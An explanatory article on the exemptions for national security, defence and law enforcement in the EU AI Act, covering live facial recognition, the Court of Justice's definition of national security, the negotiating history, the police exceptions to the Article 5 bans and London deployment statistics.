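# Law Enforcement, National Security and Defence Exemptions in AI Laws

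## Exemptions for the state in AI law and why they exist

AI laws often exempt the state from some of their rules. An exemption, or carve-out, is any provision that frees a state body, or a company working for it, from an AI rule that binds others. Police forces, intelligence services and armed forces benefit most. Most of the basic examples here come from the European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, because it contains every common kind of exemption.

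Face-matching software can compare people's faces with a database of stored faces as they pass a camera, and raise an alert when it finds a match. Lawyers call this real-time remote biometric identification, or live identification for short. (Running the same comparison later on recorded images is retrospective identification, which the Act treats more leniently.) Suppose a company sells the same software to a shop, a police force and an intelligence service, and all three use it on the same shopping street.

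The shop does not break the Act's ban on live identification, because the ban covers only law enforcement by the police and similar authorities, or by others acting on their behalf. A shopkeeper watching for known shoplifters on her own account is constrained by data protection law instead. The legislators noted in the Act's preamble that EU law already prohibits most processing of biometric data for purposes like hers, and that national data protection authorities had used that law to forbid remote identification.

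The ban applies to the police force. Its officers may scan the street only to search for missing people and the victims of certain crimes, to prevent a threat to life or a terrorist attack, or to find suspects of listed offences that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years. Their country must also have passed a law that allows such scanning, and a court or an independent authority must authorise each use.

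The intelligence service does not have to follow the Act at all. The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, a non-binding document of February 2025, contains almost exactly this example of a use outside the Act, in which an intelligence agency, or a private firm it has hired, uses live identification to gather intelligence. The seller must still build its product to the Act's requirements, even though one of its customers may ignore them, because the product is dual-use, which here means that it serves both police work and national security.

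### Three kinds of exemption

An exclusion puts an activity outside the whole law. The AI Act excludes systems used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The EU's Court of Justice defines national security narrowly, as protection of the state's essential functions against serious threats such as terrorism. The Act still covers public security, which is the general protection against crime and disorder that police ordinarily provide.

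An exception is a case that a ban itself permits, usually under conditions. The three situations in which police may scan a street are exceptions, and the legislators wrote that the ban applies "except in exhaustively listed and narrowly defined situations". The rest of the law still applies in those situations. Before scanning, the police must assess the effect on fundamental rights and, except in urgent cases, register the system. They must also notify two regulators of each use.

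A relaxed duty still binds the police or another authority, but in a weaker, later or secret form. In an emergency, officers may start scanning before they ask for authorisation, which they must request "without undue delay and at the latest within 24 hours". If the request is refused, they must stop at once and delete the data. Lazaro Cabrera (2024) lists other relaxed duties in *Pt. 2* of a series on the Act for the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil-liberties group. Police enter their high-risk systems in a closed section of the EU database, which only the Commission can read. They may also use emotion recognition without telling the people concerned, where the law permits it for investigating crime.

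The difference matters most to someone who wants to check what happened. Under an exception, a judge has a file. Under a relaxed duty, some official can usually find a record, though perhaps late and not in public. An exclusion removes the Act's documentation requirements as well as its limits, so any oversight has to come from another law.

### Bans, red lines and norms

Article 5 of the AI Act bans certain practices, and a company that breaks one of these bans risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its annual worldwide turnover, according to eucrim's *Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*. Most of these bans cover both selling and using a system. The ban on live identification covers only use, so the company in the example does not break any ban by selling to the police.

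A red line is a use of AI that governments have said, in a law, treaty or declaration, must not happen at all. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* applies the phrase to all of Article 5. This usage is common but a little too broad, because the EU generally forbids live identification by the police but permits it in three situations. The ban on building face databases by indiscriminately scraping images from the internet comes closer to a red line, because it lists no exceptions. But the Act excludes national security, so an intelligence service that scraped faces purely for that purpose would not break it.

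A norm is a shared expectation among states about what conduct is acceptable, whether or not it is written into law. States may refrain from something that no treaty forbids, and a ban passed by one parliament does not establish a norm if no other government takes it seriously.

States write bans that bind themselves partly because a state is not one actor. Parliaments vote for the bans, while police and interior ministries have to follow them, and in the EU the rules come from a level above both. Another reason is that few private firms have a reason to search a whole city for a suspect or predict who will commit a crime, so a ban that exempted the authorities would forbid very little.

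The legislators also wrote in the preamble that live identification by police can affect the private life of much of the population, create a feeling of constant surveillance and discourage people from assembling. They added that errors can affect some ethnic groups, ages or sexes more than others, and that officers acting on a live alert have little time to correct a mistake. A Commission spokesperson put the concern more simply in July 2026, saying that the EU does not want AI to allow public control over where people go each day (Sky TG24, *Riconoscimento facciale, Ue*, 2026).

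The exemptions took shape late and under pressure from governments. Smuha observes in *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council* that the EU opted for binding rules while most regulators were issuing ethics guidelines. According to European Sources Online, the Commission proposed the law in 2021, the member states settled their position in December 2022, the European Parliament settled its own in June 2023, and negotiators reached a deal that December. Investigators cited in Biometric Update's *All eyes on AI Act exemptions* concluded that France led the campaign for the exemptions, supported by Italy, Hungary, Romania, Sweden, the Czech Republic, Lithuania, Finland and Bulgaria. Alexandra Geese, a Green member of the Parliament, complained in Computer Weekly's *EU’s AI Act fails to protect the rule of law* that the member states had weakened the list of bans.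 The bans took effect in February 2025. Amendments of July 2026, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), banned two more kinds of AI system, those that make sexual images of real people without their consent and those that make child abuse material. The amendments did not change the national security exclusion.

### The case for exempting the state

EU governments justify the exemption first by the treaties. Member states never gave the Union power over national security, which the Treaty on European Union leaves as their "sole responsibility". The legislators cited that article as a ground for the AI Act's exclusion. For military uses, they added that public international law is the better place for rules on lethal force. The treaty argument is sound within limits, but the Court of Justice held in 2020 that a government cannot escape EU law merely by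 stating that a measure protects national security. The legal scholar Plixavra Vogiatzoglou argues in Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* (2024) that the exclusion goes further than the Court's judgments allow, since it also covers private companies working for the state. No court has yet ruled on the point.

The second reason is secrecy, which the legislators alluded to when they mentioned the "operational needs" of national security work. A public register showing which service had bought face-matching software, and where it had installed the cameras, would help the people being watched avoid them. This is a good argument for closed registers and for judges with security clearance, but a weaker one for having no rules, because the police also have secrets to keep and the legislators dealt with that by closing a section of the database to the public.

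Another reason for the exemptions is the state's duty to protect life. A minister would struggle to justify banning a camera that could find an abducted child in an hour. All three of the EU's exceptions for live identification rest on similar reasoning. Supporters of police use also point to results. il Giornale's *Intelligenza artificiale per la sicurezza delle città* (2026) describes a trial by London's Metropolitan Police and reports that crime fell by 10.5% in the test area. That figure does not separate the effect of the cameras from that of extra officers or of offenders moving a few streets away. It also concerns crime in general, whereas the EU's exceptions cover grave and specific cases.

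Governments also fear that their rivals will not be bound by similar rules. Two states would both be better off if neither used some capability, but each would be worst off if it alone held back. Neither can inspect the other's secret programmes, so both keep their options open. This argument is common in defence debates, though legislators did not mention rivals when they justified the EU's exclusion. Its strength depends on whether a rival's use of the capability harms the state that abstains. Autonomous weapons plainly could cause such harm. But a democracy loses very little by declining to scan its citizens' faces in public when a rival scans its own, so in that case the argument mostly adds support for an exemption that governments want for other reasons.

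### The case against

Critics argue that an exemption for the state frees the user legislators had most reason to fear, because the state has the most power to do what the ban forbids. A shop that matches a face can ask a customer to leave, but a state can arrest her, refuse her entry at a border or open a file on her, and it holds the passport photographs of almost everyone. Ella Jakubowska of the campaign network European Digital Rights (EDRi) told Computer Weekly that the national security exemption was a "get-out-of-jail-free card" for countries and companies. Critics usually give protest as an example. In EDRi's *The AI Act isn’t enough* (2025), the Slovenian group Danes je nov dan warns that authorities could cite national security to put a demonstration under AI surveillance, and that this possibility alone could keep people at home.

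Terrorism is the legal weak point because it appears both in the Court's definition of national security and in the list of exceptions for the police. Lazaro Cabrera imagines officers using face recognition to look for a terrorism suspect at a large gathering. They could proceed under the exception, with a judge's approval and an impact assessment, or they could allude to national security and skip both. In its guidelines, the Commission says the Act applies whenever police use AI to prevent or investigate crime. That reading would close most of the gap, but the guidelines are not binding, and the agency itself first decides whether the Act applies, often in secret.

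Such powers also tend to expand. Tech Policy Press' *When National Security Becomes a Shield for Evading AI Accountability* describes how a 2015 French law let the intelligence services run algorithms over large sets of communications metadata to detect terrorism, and how the authorities have since extended the monitoring to websites, messaging apps and web searches. France did this largely through open legislation and mostly before the AI Act existed, so the case is evidence that these powers expand over time, but not that France was trying to evade accountability.

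Vogiatzoglou, a critic of the exclusion, suspects it may matter less in practice than either side expects. Security agencies often depend on commercial suppliers, and a supplier that also sells to the police may not find it profitable to build a separate version free of the Act's requirements. If she is right, the agencies will end up with compliant products, though they would still be free to use them in ways the Act forbids to others.

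So far there is little practice to settle the matter. The bans have applied since February 2025, but the rules for enforcing them took effect only on 2 August 2026 (European Commission, *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689*, 2026). A year after the bans began, the Future of Privacy Forum knew of no announced enforcement action. Real cases are now arriving, such as Italy's use of live face recognition, which it had switched on by 1 October 2026 (McConvey, *Italy switches on real-time facial recognition as EU calculates risk*, 2026).

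### How to judge an exemption

Exemptions may have effects beyond the agencies that use them. They may influence the systems that companies build and export. A firm may design for its least regulated customer, or it may build everything to the stricter standard because one product is cheaper than two, and buyers abroad will receive whichever version it makes. Exemptions may also weaken the bans themselves if foreign governments see a state do what it has forbidden and conclude that the ban was never serious. But a narrow exception may instead make a ban tolerable enough to last. Scholars who study how norms weaken have found examples that bear on this question.

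Both questions depend on the exemption's details, which are easiest to work through in a fixed order. For example, a police force might scan faces outside a football stadium and cite a terrorist threat.

1. Establish who is acting, for whom and for what purpose. In the EU the purpose decides, so a private contractor scanning for an intelligence service may fall outside the Act while a police officer looking for a robber does not.
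2. Find the rule that would apply if no exemption existed. At the stadium it is the ban on live identification in publicly accessible places.
3. Decide which kind of exemption the force relies on. National security would be an exclusion, the prevention of a terrorist attack an exception, and authorisation after the scanning has begun a relaxed duty. One operation can involve more than one of them.
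4. Read the conditions, and ask who outside the force checks them and when.
5. List the law that remains. Data protection rules, human rights treaties and the national constitution may still apply where the AI law does not.
6. Follow the product. Find out whether the supplier made a special version for the state, and who else can buy it.
7. Watch conduct over time: how often the force scans, whether the list of permitted purposes grows, and whether the government still objects when other states do the same.
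8. Try a narrower wording. If the force could have scanned the stadium under the police exception, and applied for authorisation within 24 hours, it had no need of the exclusion.

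## How to tell whether a system falls outside the EU AI Act

Article 2(3) of the AI Act excludes military, defence and national security work. The exclusion depends on what someone is doing with a system and why, and it lists no agencies or types of software. The same software can therefore be outside the Act for one use and inside it for another.

### The wording of Article 2(3)

The law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2 Scope* reproduces the full article with the related parts of the preamble. Under the exemption's opening sentence, the Act does not apply to areas outside EU law or affect member states' powers over national security. The main sentence exempts AI systems "where and in so far" as someone supplies, installs or uses them "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The final sentence also exempts systems that have not been sold or installed in the EU,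 if their output is used there only for those purposes. For example, an army that buys image analysis from a company running its software in Texas stays outside the Act if it uses the results only for defence.

The word "exclusively" applies to each activity separately. A company that sells the same face-matching software to the police and to an intelligence service must therefore meet the Act's requirements, while the intelligence service has no duties under the Act. *Recital 24* in the Act's preamble, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, explains this. Without it, "exclusively" could be read as covering every use of a product over its lifetime, and a single police customer would then bring the intelligence service's own use under the Act. Recitals guide interpretation but, unlike the articles, are not binding.

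In *Beyond the Scope?*, a master's thesis at the University of Gothenburg, Emil Laag asks who decides whether a purpose is exclusive. In practice the supplier decides when it sells the system and the agency decides when it uses it, and neither needs prior approval. However, the supplier's label is probably not enough to exempt a system. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) would treat a system as high-risk if its supplier disclaimed high-risk uses in its terms of service but promoted them in its sales material. Similarly, a supplier that marked its product "national security only" and then demonstrated it to police chiefs could expect the Commission to disregard the label.

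"With or without modification" means that an agency can stay outside the Act whether it uses an ordinary commercial product as sold or retrains it on its own data.

The phrase "regardless of the type of entity" extends the exclusion to private contractors. It also means that an intelligence service is not exempt simply because it is an intelligence service. The Act's definition of law enforcement includes work done on behalf of the police, so the Act covers an intelligence service's work when it helps detectives find a burglar. The phrase also sets no limit on nationality. In *France spearheads member state campaign to dilute European AI regulation* (Maggiore, Miñano and Schumann, 2025), a lawyer with the conservative group in the European Parliament said that France could ask the Chinese government to take satellite pictures and sell it the data.

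Under Recital 24, a system built for the military or for national security comes within the Act when someone uses it, "temporarily or permanently", for other purposes, such as civilian, humanitarian, law enforcement or public security purposes. Whoever puts it to the new use must make it comply with the Act, unless it already does. The *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) add that the user has to verify compliance before the new use begins.

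Article 2(4) excludes police and courts of non-EU countries when they use AI in cooperating with the EU or a member state on law enforcement, provided that their country offers adequate safeguards for fundamental rights. The regulators who supervise police AI are supposed to assess those safeguards. European police who receive the results must still use them lawfully.

### What the Court of Justice means by national security

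The Act does not define national security. The definition comes from a judgment of the EU's Court of Justice about telephone and internet records. French and Belgian law required telecoms companies to keep data on all their customers' communications, such as who contacted whom, when and from where. Campaigners including the French digital rights group La Quadrature du Net challenged these laws, and the national courts referred questions to the Court. The EU Agency for Fundamental Rights' *La Quadrature du Net and Others v Premier ministre and Others* (2020) lists automated analysis of the data and real-time access to it among the matters before the Court, along with blanket retention.

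In its judgment of 6 October 2020, the Court held that national security concerns the essential functions of the state and the most basic interests of society. It includes preventing and punishing acts that could seriously destabilise a country's "constitutional, political, economic or social structures", particularly acts that directly threaten the population or the state itself, such as terrorism.

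The Court of Justice of the EU distinguished threats to national security from matters of public security by their nature and particular seriousness. Fighting crime, even serious crime, is a matter of public security, and so is the general risk of disturbances, even grave ones. The Court allowed governments to order blanket retention of communications data only for national security, for a limited period, and only while they face a threat that is genuine and present or foreseeable. It later decided that national security does not cover road safety (2021) or the organisation of the courts (2023).

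Terrorism aside, some cases are easy to classify, such as a brawl outside a stadium (public security) or a plot to overthrow the government (national security). But Plixavra Vogiatzoglou, writing in Verfassungsblog, points out that EU law elsewhere defines public security in much the same terms as national security. A 2018 regulation on non-personal data, for example, refers to threats to the functioning of institutions and the survival of the population. The remaining difference is one of degree and timing, since a national security threat is severe and present or foreseeable, while a public security threat is general and permanent. A supplier cannot apply that test when it sells a product, because it does not know what threat the buyer will face later. The test is not much easier to apply to an extremist group that both the police and the domestic intelligence service have been watching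 for years.

The judgment also limited the exemption according to who performs the activity. The Court accepted that EU data protection law does not cover security activities that the state carries out entirely by itself. But when a government obliges private companies to keep data or hand it over, EU law applies to that processing, even if its purpose is national security.

### Whether the clause conflicts with the ruling

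In 2020 the Court drew a distinction based on whether a private company was involved, but the exception in Article 2(3) applies regardless. Vogiatzoglou argues that the legislators could not disregard this distinction, because the Court's case law is part of the EU's primary law, which overrides regulations such as the AI Act. She qualifies this argument with "arguably", but she does say that the exception contravenes earlier rulings.

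A good reply is that legislators may set the scope of their own laws. In 2020 the Court was mainly interpreting the ePrivacy Directive, a 2002 law on the confidentiality of communications. One article of that directive excluded state security activities, but another regulated the national measures that governments could impose on telecoms companies for security reasons, and the Court had to interpret the two together. The treaties do not oblige the EU to regulate AI, and a law confined to civilian AI would be valid.

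The reply seems right about the Act's own duties, but it helps governments less than it might appear to because Article 2(7) leaves EU data protection law in place. A firm that runs face matching for an intelligence service may have no duties under the AI Act and still have to follow data protection rules as the Court read them in 2020. The reply is also weaker when applied to the first sentence of Article 2(3), which concerns member states' own powers over national security, whatever type of body they entrust with the work. Legislators cannot enlarge the powers that the treaties leave to governments, although they can decide what the AI Act covers.

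A court might avoid the conflict by accepting that the exclusion covers contractors but reading "national security" narrowly, since the Court of Justice has long interpreted security exceptions to EU law strictly. The exclusion would remain valid, but a government could not rely on it by calling ordinary policing national security.

No court is known to have ruled on these questions. Laag found no case law on the Act in late 2024, and Vogiatzoglou wrote that until a case arises, the Commission and national authorities are responsible for keeping the exception within its limits. Cases are hard to bring because people rarely learn that an intelligence service has scanned them, let alone prove it. Governments also might not invoke the exception openly. When Tech Policy Press examined Hungary's use of face recognition against protesters, the government had not relied on national security to justify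 it.

### How the clause got into the Act

EU governments first responded to the 2020 judgment in 2021, when they proposed a broad national security exception for the ePrivacy Regulation, which was meant to replace the 2002 directive. The exception would have covered both public and private bodies. Vogiatzoglou calls the AI Act's provision "almost verbatim" the same. The ePrivacy Regulation never passed, and the Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal.

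The Commission's April 2021 proposal for the AI Act excluded only systems for military purposes. Slovenia, which chaired the Council of the EU (where national governments negotiate laws) in the second half of that year, argued that public international law is the better place for rules on lethal force. The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL, 2022) quoted that passage in a critique of the Act's scope. It also noted that the EU treaties refer to military "or" defence matters, as though the two might differ. The exclusion in the final Act covers military, defence and national security purposes.

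Maggiore and her colleagues at Investigate Europe, a journalists' cooperative, used more than 100 documents from closed meetings of the member states' ambassadors to reconstruct how the exclusion grew. On 18 November 2022, less than three weeks before the Council settled its position, the French representative said the exclusion of security and defence "must be maintained at all costs". Eight governments backed France at a later meeting. The European Parliament's position of June 2023 excluded only military systems, so the Council and Parliament had to settle the matter in the final negotiations. A source on the Parliament's side told the journalists, "This battle was one of the toughest and we lost it."

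The same documents show governments working on the bans one by one in the autumn of 2023:

- Spain, which then chaired the Council, defended predictive policing in October as an important tool. A month later Ireland, the Czech Republic and Finland also opposed a complete ban on it.
- On 15 November France warned that companies might move to regions "where fundamental rights did not play a role".
- On 24 November France asked negotiators to let police search for people by signs of religious or political belief, such as a badge, when those people are involved in violent extremism or pose a terrorist risk.
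- Later that month France, Italy, Cyprus, Estonia, Latvia, Bulgaria and Hungary sought to add to the list of crimes for which police may use live identification. Greece demanded that prisons and border zones be exempt from any ban.

The final talks opened on 6 December 2023 and ran for a day and a half. An official who was there said the negotiators reached the bans at six in the morning, after a night without sleep.

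The minutes are strong evidence of what governments asked for, but weaker evidence for some of the effects the journalists describe, such as that police with national security concerns could freely put demonstrations under AI surveillance. The Commission reads the Act as always covering police work against crime and threats to public security, and a police force claiming the exemption would have to show that it was doing something else. The experts Maggiore and colleagues interviewed disagreed about how much the exemptions would matter. Anton Ekker, a Dutch digital rights lawyer, expected little practical impact because national constitutions still protect people. Rosamunde van Brakel of the Vrije Universiteit Brussel answered that such protection mostly comes after the violation, and that the people affected are often the least able to complain.

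### One tool, three users

Suppose an intelligence service buys a tool that compares faces on live cameras with a watchlist. The supplier has no other customers for the tool and advertises it only for this purpose. The service uses it to find members of a terrorist cell.

At this stage the Act does not apply to the supplier or the service, so the supplier need not document the tool or test it to the Act's standards, and the service needs no authorisation under the Act. Data protection law may still apply. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and the Law Enforcement Directive, its counterpart for the police, both exclude national security, but Vogiatzoglou reads the 2020 judgment to mean that they apply when the data came from a company or a police force. If the service takes its footage from a shopping centre's cameras, the shopping centre must have a lawful basis for handing it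 over. Whether EU law also governs what the service then does with the footage is less certain, since the Court's reasoning concerned the duties that governments place on companies.

The service now lends the tool to the police for a weekend so that they can look for an armed robber. The Act applies from the first police use, however short the loan. The ban on live identification is already in force, so the police must fit within one of its exceptions and obtain authorisation. Calling the weekend a trial would not exempt it, because the Act's exclusion for research and testing does not cover tests in real-world conditions. The Commission gives the example of a town that tries out face recognition on volunteers in the streets during carnival. The ban might not apply in Denmark or Ireland, because their opt-outs from EU justice policy allow them to decide not to apply it.

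The police may also lack documents that the Act requires. Remote face matching is on the Act's list of high-risk uses, reproduced in Springlex's *Annex III High-risk AI systems referred to in Article 6(2)* (2024), so the system needs risk management, testing and technical documentation, none of which the supplier had to produce. Under Article 25, a body that gives a system a new, high-risk purpose can itself become its provider, and would then be responsible for the design as well as the use. The amendments of July 2026 require the original provider to share documentation and technical access with the new one, unless it clearly specified that the system was not to become high-risk. A supplier that sold only for national security could argue that it does not owe this help because its sale fell outside the Act. A prudent police force would therefore insist on the documents before accepting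 the loan.

Amendments to the Act postponed the high-risk duties for listed uses to 2 December 2027. For high-risk systems that are already in service by then and intended for public authorities, the deadline is 2 August 2030. It is unclear which date applies to a tool that an intelligence service bought before December 2027 and lends to the police afterwards. The purchase was outside the Act, so it may not count as putting the tool into service.

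The police probably cannot avoid the Act by asking a national security service to run a search on its own system, since a search on their behalf is law enforcement. The European Commission explains in its draft guidelines that the words "on behalf of" in the list of high-risk uses are there to prevent this kind of circumvention. Tip-offs are harder to deal with. If the service scans a square for its own purposes, happens to recognise a robber and tells the police, Recital 24 does not clearly apply, because it concerns the use of the system and not the use of its results. Repeated tip-offs about ordinary criminals would suggest that national security was no longer the system's exclusive purpose, but someone outside the service would have to find out about them.

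Finally, border guards borrow the tool to look for people on the watchlist among arriving travellers. Border control is not an excluded purpose, so the Act still applies, but the ban on live identification probably does not. The ban covers only publicly accessible spaces, which, under the Act's preamble, should not include prisons or border control. The arrivals hall beyond the checkpoint may well be publicly accessible, however. Searching a queue for people on a list is a high-risk use, while checking that a traveller matches the photograph in her own passport is not. If the tool became part of one of the EU's large border databases before 2 August 2027, that component would have until the end of 2030 to comply. The EU's border agency, Frontex, could not claim the national security exclusion for its own work, since the Commission treats its activities as within the Act.

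| User and purpose | AI Act | Data protection law | Human rights law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence service, terrorist cell | Does not apply | National law, and EU law at least where companies must supply data | European Convention on Human Rights and national constitution; the EU Charter where EU law applies |
| Police, armed robber | Applies, including the ban on live identification | Law Enforcement Directive, which allows the use of biometric data only where strictly necessary | The Convention, the constitution and the Charter |
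| Border guards, watchlist | Applies, mostly as duties for high-risk systems | GDPR for immigration control, Law Enforcement Directive for crime | The Convention, the constitution and the Charter |

The European Convention on Human Rights, which binds every EU member state, has no general exclusion for national security. Article 8 allows a state to interfere with private life for national security only if the interference has a basis in law and is necessary in a democratic society. A person whom the intelligence service had scanned could therefore complain to the national courts and then to the European Court of Human Rights, even though she had no claim under the AI Act. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights binds governments only when they implement EU law. Whether it applies to the intelligence service therefore depends, as with data protection law, on how far the 2020 judgment extends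 when a private company has supplied the data.

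## How police can use the exceptions to the EU's bans

The AI Act applies to police work against crime, so a police force can do something Article 5 bans only if the wording of the ban itself allows it. How much the bans allow varies widely, and some allow nothing. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists nine banned practices. The table below splits the newest into two parts because the police have an exception to only one of them. The table is based on Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law firm's marked-up copy of the Act as amended in July 2026.

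| Banned practice | Effect on the police |
|---|---|
| Manipulation or deception that causes significant harm | Binds in full |
| Exploiting someone's age, disability or poverty in a way that causes significant harm | Binds in full |
| Social scoring that leads to unjustified treatment | Binds in full |
| Building face databases by untargeted scraping | Binds in full |
| Sexual images of an identifiable person without consent | Binds in full |
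| Child sexual abuse material | Exception for authorities with a legal power to make it, for example to investigate crime |
| Live identification in publicly accessible places | Three exceptions, all subject to authorisation |
| Predicting that a person will commit a crime | Covers only predictions based solely on profiling or personality traits |
| Using biometric data to infer a person's race, politics, religion or similar traits | Exception for labelling lawfully acquired data and for some sorting by police |
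| Inferring emotions | Covers only workplaces and schools, with an exception for medical and safety reasons |

The scraping ban covers systems that create or expand a face database, so a police force that only searches a database someone else has scraped could argue that the ban does not apply. Data protection law would be the stronger ground for stopping such searches.

### Bans that reach only part of police work

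The EU bans crime prediction only when it is based "solely" on a person's profile or personality traits. The ban covers software that rates every young man in a district by his age, address and friends. It still allows a detective to use software to help assess one of those men if she already has verifiable facts linking him to a crime, such as a phone record that places him at a burglary. Software that combines a profile with one hard fact, such as an earlier conviction, probably falls outside the ban and counts as a high-risk system instead. The European Commission's guidelines also exclude predictions about places, companies and administrative offences from the ban.

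The European Parliament had wanted a much wider ban. Its June 2023 text covered groups as well as individuals, and predictions that used a person's location or past offences, according to the legal scholar García Majado in *Prohibited AI Practices under the EU AI Act*. She links the narrower final ban to the interests of member states that already used such tools.

Parliament also tried and failed to ban emotion recognition by police and border authorities. The ban that passed covers workplaces and schools. Legislators justified it by the technology's unreliability and by the power employers have over staff and schools have over pupils. García Majado objects that both reasons apply at least as strongly to a police station, and she seems right. The result is odd, because a police chief may not use software to read her officers' emotions at work, but the officers may use it on a suspect, subject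 to the duties for high-risk systems.

The exception for biometric categorisation is badly drafted. The ban does not cover "categorizing of biometric data in the area of law enforcement". Read widely, that would let police sort people by presumed race or religion. Read narrowly, it only lets them sort images they hold lawfully, for instance by hair colour, the example in the Act's preamble. The ban's legal basis supports the narrow reading. According to *Prohibited practices*, an overview by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, the EU relied on its data protection powers for three restrictions on police, including the one on biometric categorisation. The legislators would hardly have needed those powers if they had meant to leave police free to categorise people in this way.

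### Searching a crowd for one man

Suppose police in an EU country expect a man wanted for murder to attend a street festival on Saturday. They want to run live face recognition at one of the entrances.

1. They need a national law. Article 5 gives the police no power to scan, and each country decides whether to allow it and for which of the Act's aims and offences. Italy and Hungary have legislated on police face recognition. In a country without such a law, the police may not scan a crowd even for a kidnapped child.
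2. The search must be strictly necessary for one of three aims. The police may look for missing people and for specific victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation. They may act to prevent a specific, substantial and imminent threat to life or physical safety, or the threat of a terrorist attack. And they may look for the suspects of offences on a list of sixteen categories, if national law sets a maximum sentence of at least four years. Murder, rape, drug trafficking and armed robbery are on the list. Shoplifting and ordinary burglary are not.
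3. They must complete a fundamental rights impact assessment, a document describing who the system will affect, what could go wrong and how staff will supervise it. They must also register the system.
4. They send a reasoned request to a court, or to an independent administrative authority whose decisions are binding. It may agree only if objective evidence or clear indications show that the scanning is necessary and proportionate, and limited in time, place and the people sought.
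5. If the police learn of the man's plans an hour before the festival, they may start scanning and request authorisation within 24 hours. Registration can also wait. The Act has no such allowance for the impact assessment, so a force that wants to use the urgent route has to prepare one in advance.
6. If the court refuses, the police must stop at once and delete the data, including any results.
7. An alert is not enough to act on. The police may use the system only to confirm the identity of the person they are targeting, and may not take a decision with adverse legal effects on the strength of its output alone.
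8. The police notify the market surveillance authority, which enforces the Act, and the data protection authority of each use. The two regulators report to the Commission every year, and the Commission publishes annual figures for the EU.

The conditions are strict on paper, but two are looser than they appear. A threat to life must be imminent, while the threat of a terrorist attack need only be "genuine and foreseeable", which is close to the test that the Court of Justice uses for national security. The police must also request authorisation within 24 hours, but the Act sets no deadline for the answer. If they scan the crowd at a weekend festival and request authorisation on Sunday, a judge could refuse it on Tuesday, after the festival has ended. The police would then have to delete the data, but the Act leaves open what happens to anyone they have arrested in the meantime, so national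 criminal procedure would have to settle that.

Outsiders will learn little from the reports, which cover how many authorisations the courts granted or refused and leave out sensitive operational data. Article 5 does not require police forces to publish where they scanned or how many people passed the cameras.

García Majado notes that the text Parliament voted for in June 2023 prohibited live identification without exceptions, whoever used it. The version negotiated in December applies only to law enforcement, and it bans only use, not sale. She finds no clear reason why the legislators were more lenient on sale than they were with most of the other practices in Article 5. One plausible reason is that a country could not use the ban's three exceptions if no one were allowed to sell it the equipment.

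### What a scan of 36,938 faces involves

No EU police force publishes figures as detailed as those of London's Metropolitan Police, which is outside the EU and does not have to follow the Act. Its *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026) lists every deployment of its live facial recognition cameras. On 31 August 2026, officers ran them for nine hours during a public event at Bishops Bridge Road, with a watchlist of 18,681 people. The software processed an estimated 36,938 faces and raised 21 alerts, of which officers confirmed 20 as correct and one as false. They arrested ten people, dealt with four in other ways and took no action over the other seven.

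The force reports a false-alert rate of 0.0027% for that day, which is one false alert divided by 36,938 faces. An officer who has just received an alert needs to know how many alerts were wrong, which was one in 21, or nearly 5%. Both figures are correct, but the first is much smaller mainly because it counts everyone who passed, and almost none of them were on the list.

Suppose police at the festival were looking for one murder suspect rather than a watchlist like London's. If 36,938 faces passed the camera, the software would still scan all of them, because it cannot tell whether a face is his until it has measured it and compared it with his photograph.

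A watchlist of one reduces mistakes. In London the software made up to 690 million comparisons (36,938 faces times 18,681 entries) and produced one false alert. With one entry it would make 36,938 comparisons. If false alerts fall in proportion to comparisons, which is a rough assumption, the police could expect one false alert in about 18,700 such festivals. Limiting the time and place of scanning protects the privacy of the other people in the crowd, which a shorter list does not. London's cameras processed about 4,100 faces an hour, so a court that allowed one hour of scanning at one entrance, instead of nine hours, would prevent nearly 33,000 scans.

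Sometimes the person police are looking for never passes the cameras. British Transport Police scanned more than 330,000 faces at London railway stations in a pilot that produced one false alert and no correct ones, according to Big Brother Watch's *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026). Big Brother Watch, which campaigns against the technology, called the figures "laughable". The pilot shows how many faces police can scan without finding anyone they are looking for, though it does not show that the cameras never work.

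The Metropolitan Police reports better results. Its *Met wins judicial review over use of Live Facial Recognition* reports more than 2,100 arrests in all. The force also says that over three million faces passed its cameras in a single year and that the software raised only 12 false alerts, none of which led to an arrest. The arrests are good evidence that the cameras find wanted people, but they do not show how many of those people officers would have found anyway. The deployment list also leaves out people on the watchlist whom the software failed to recognise.

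It is harder to tell whether the software is biased. The BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'* describes an earlier report in which the force counted ten false alerts, eight of them involving people from Black ethnic backgrounds. The force said the imbalance was not statistically significant, but that depends on the share of Black people among the faces scanned. If the share was half and the software was equally likely to give a false alert for anyone, eight or more of the ten alerts would involve Black people by chance about once in 18 times. If the share was 30%, this would happen about once in 600 times. The make-up of the watchlist also matters, because the software can only mistake a face for one on the list.

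The London deployment would probably be illegal in the EU, where police may scan only to confirm the identity of someone they are specifically targeting. A court might stretch that to a handful of named suspects, but it would be difficult to stretch it to the 18,681 people on the London list. That list also looks like a standing list, because its size hardly changes from one street to the next. It grew from about 16,800 names in early January 2026 to about 18,500 in mid-October.

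### Searching recorded images

If the police miss the suspect on Saturday, they can run the festival's recorded footage through the same software on Monday. The Act does not ban this retrospective identification, but it treats it as a high-risk use and sets conditions for it in Article 26(10).

| | Live identification | Retrospective identification |
|---|---|---|
| Offences | Sixteen categories, with a maximum sentence of at least four years | Any criminal offence |
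| Specific national law | Required | Not required by the AI Act |
| Who authorises | A court or an independent authority | A court, or an administrative authority whose decisions a court can review |
| Starting before authorisation | Only in urgent cases, with a request within 24 hours | Allowed without proof of urgency, with a request within 48 hours |
| Use without any authorisation | Never | To identify a potential suspect for the first time, from verifiable facts linked to the offence |
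| Reporting | Notice of each use to two regulators, which report yearly to the Commission | A record in the police file and a yearly report to the same regulators |
| Start date | 2 February 2025 | 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2030 for systems already in service |

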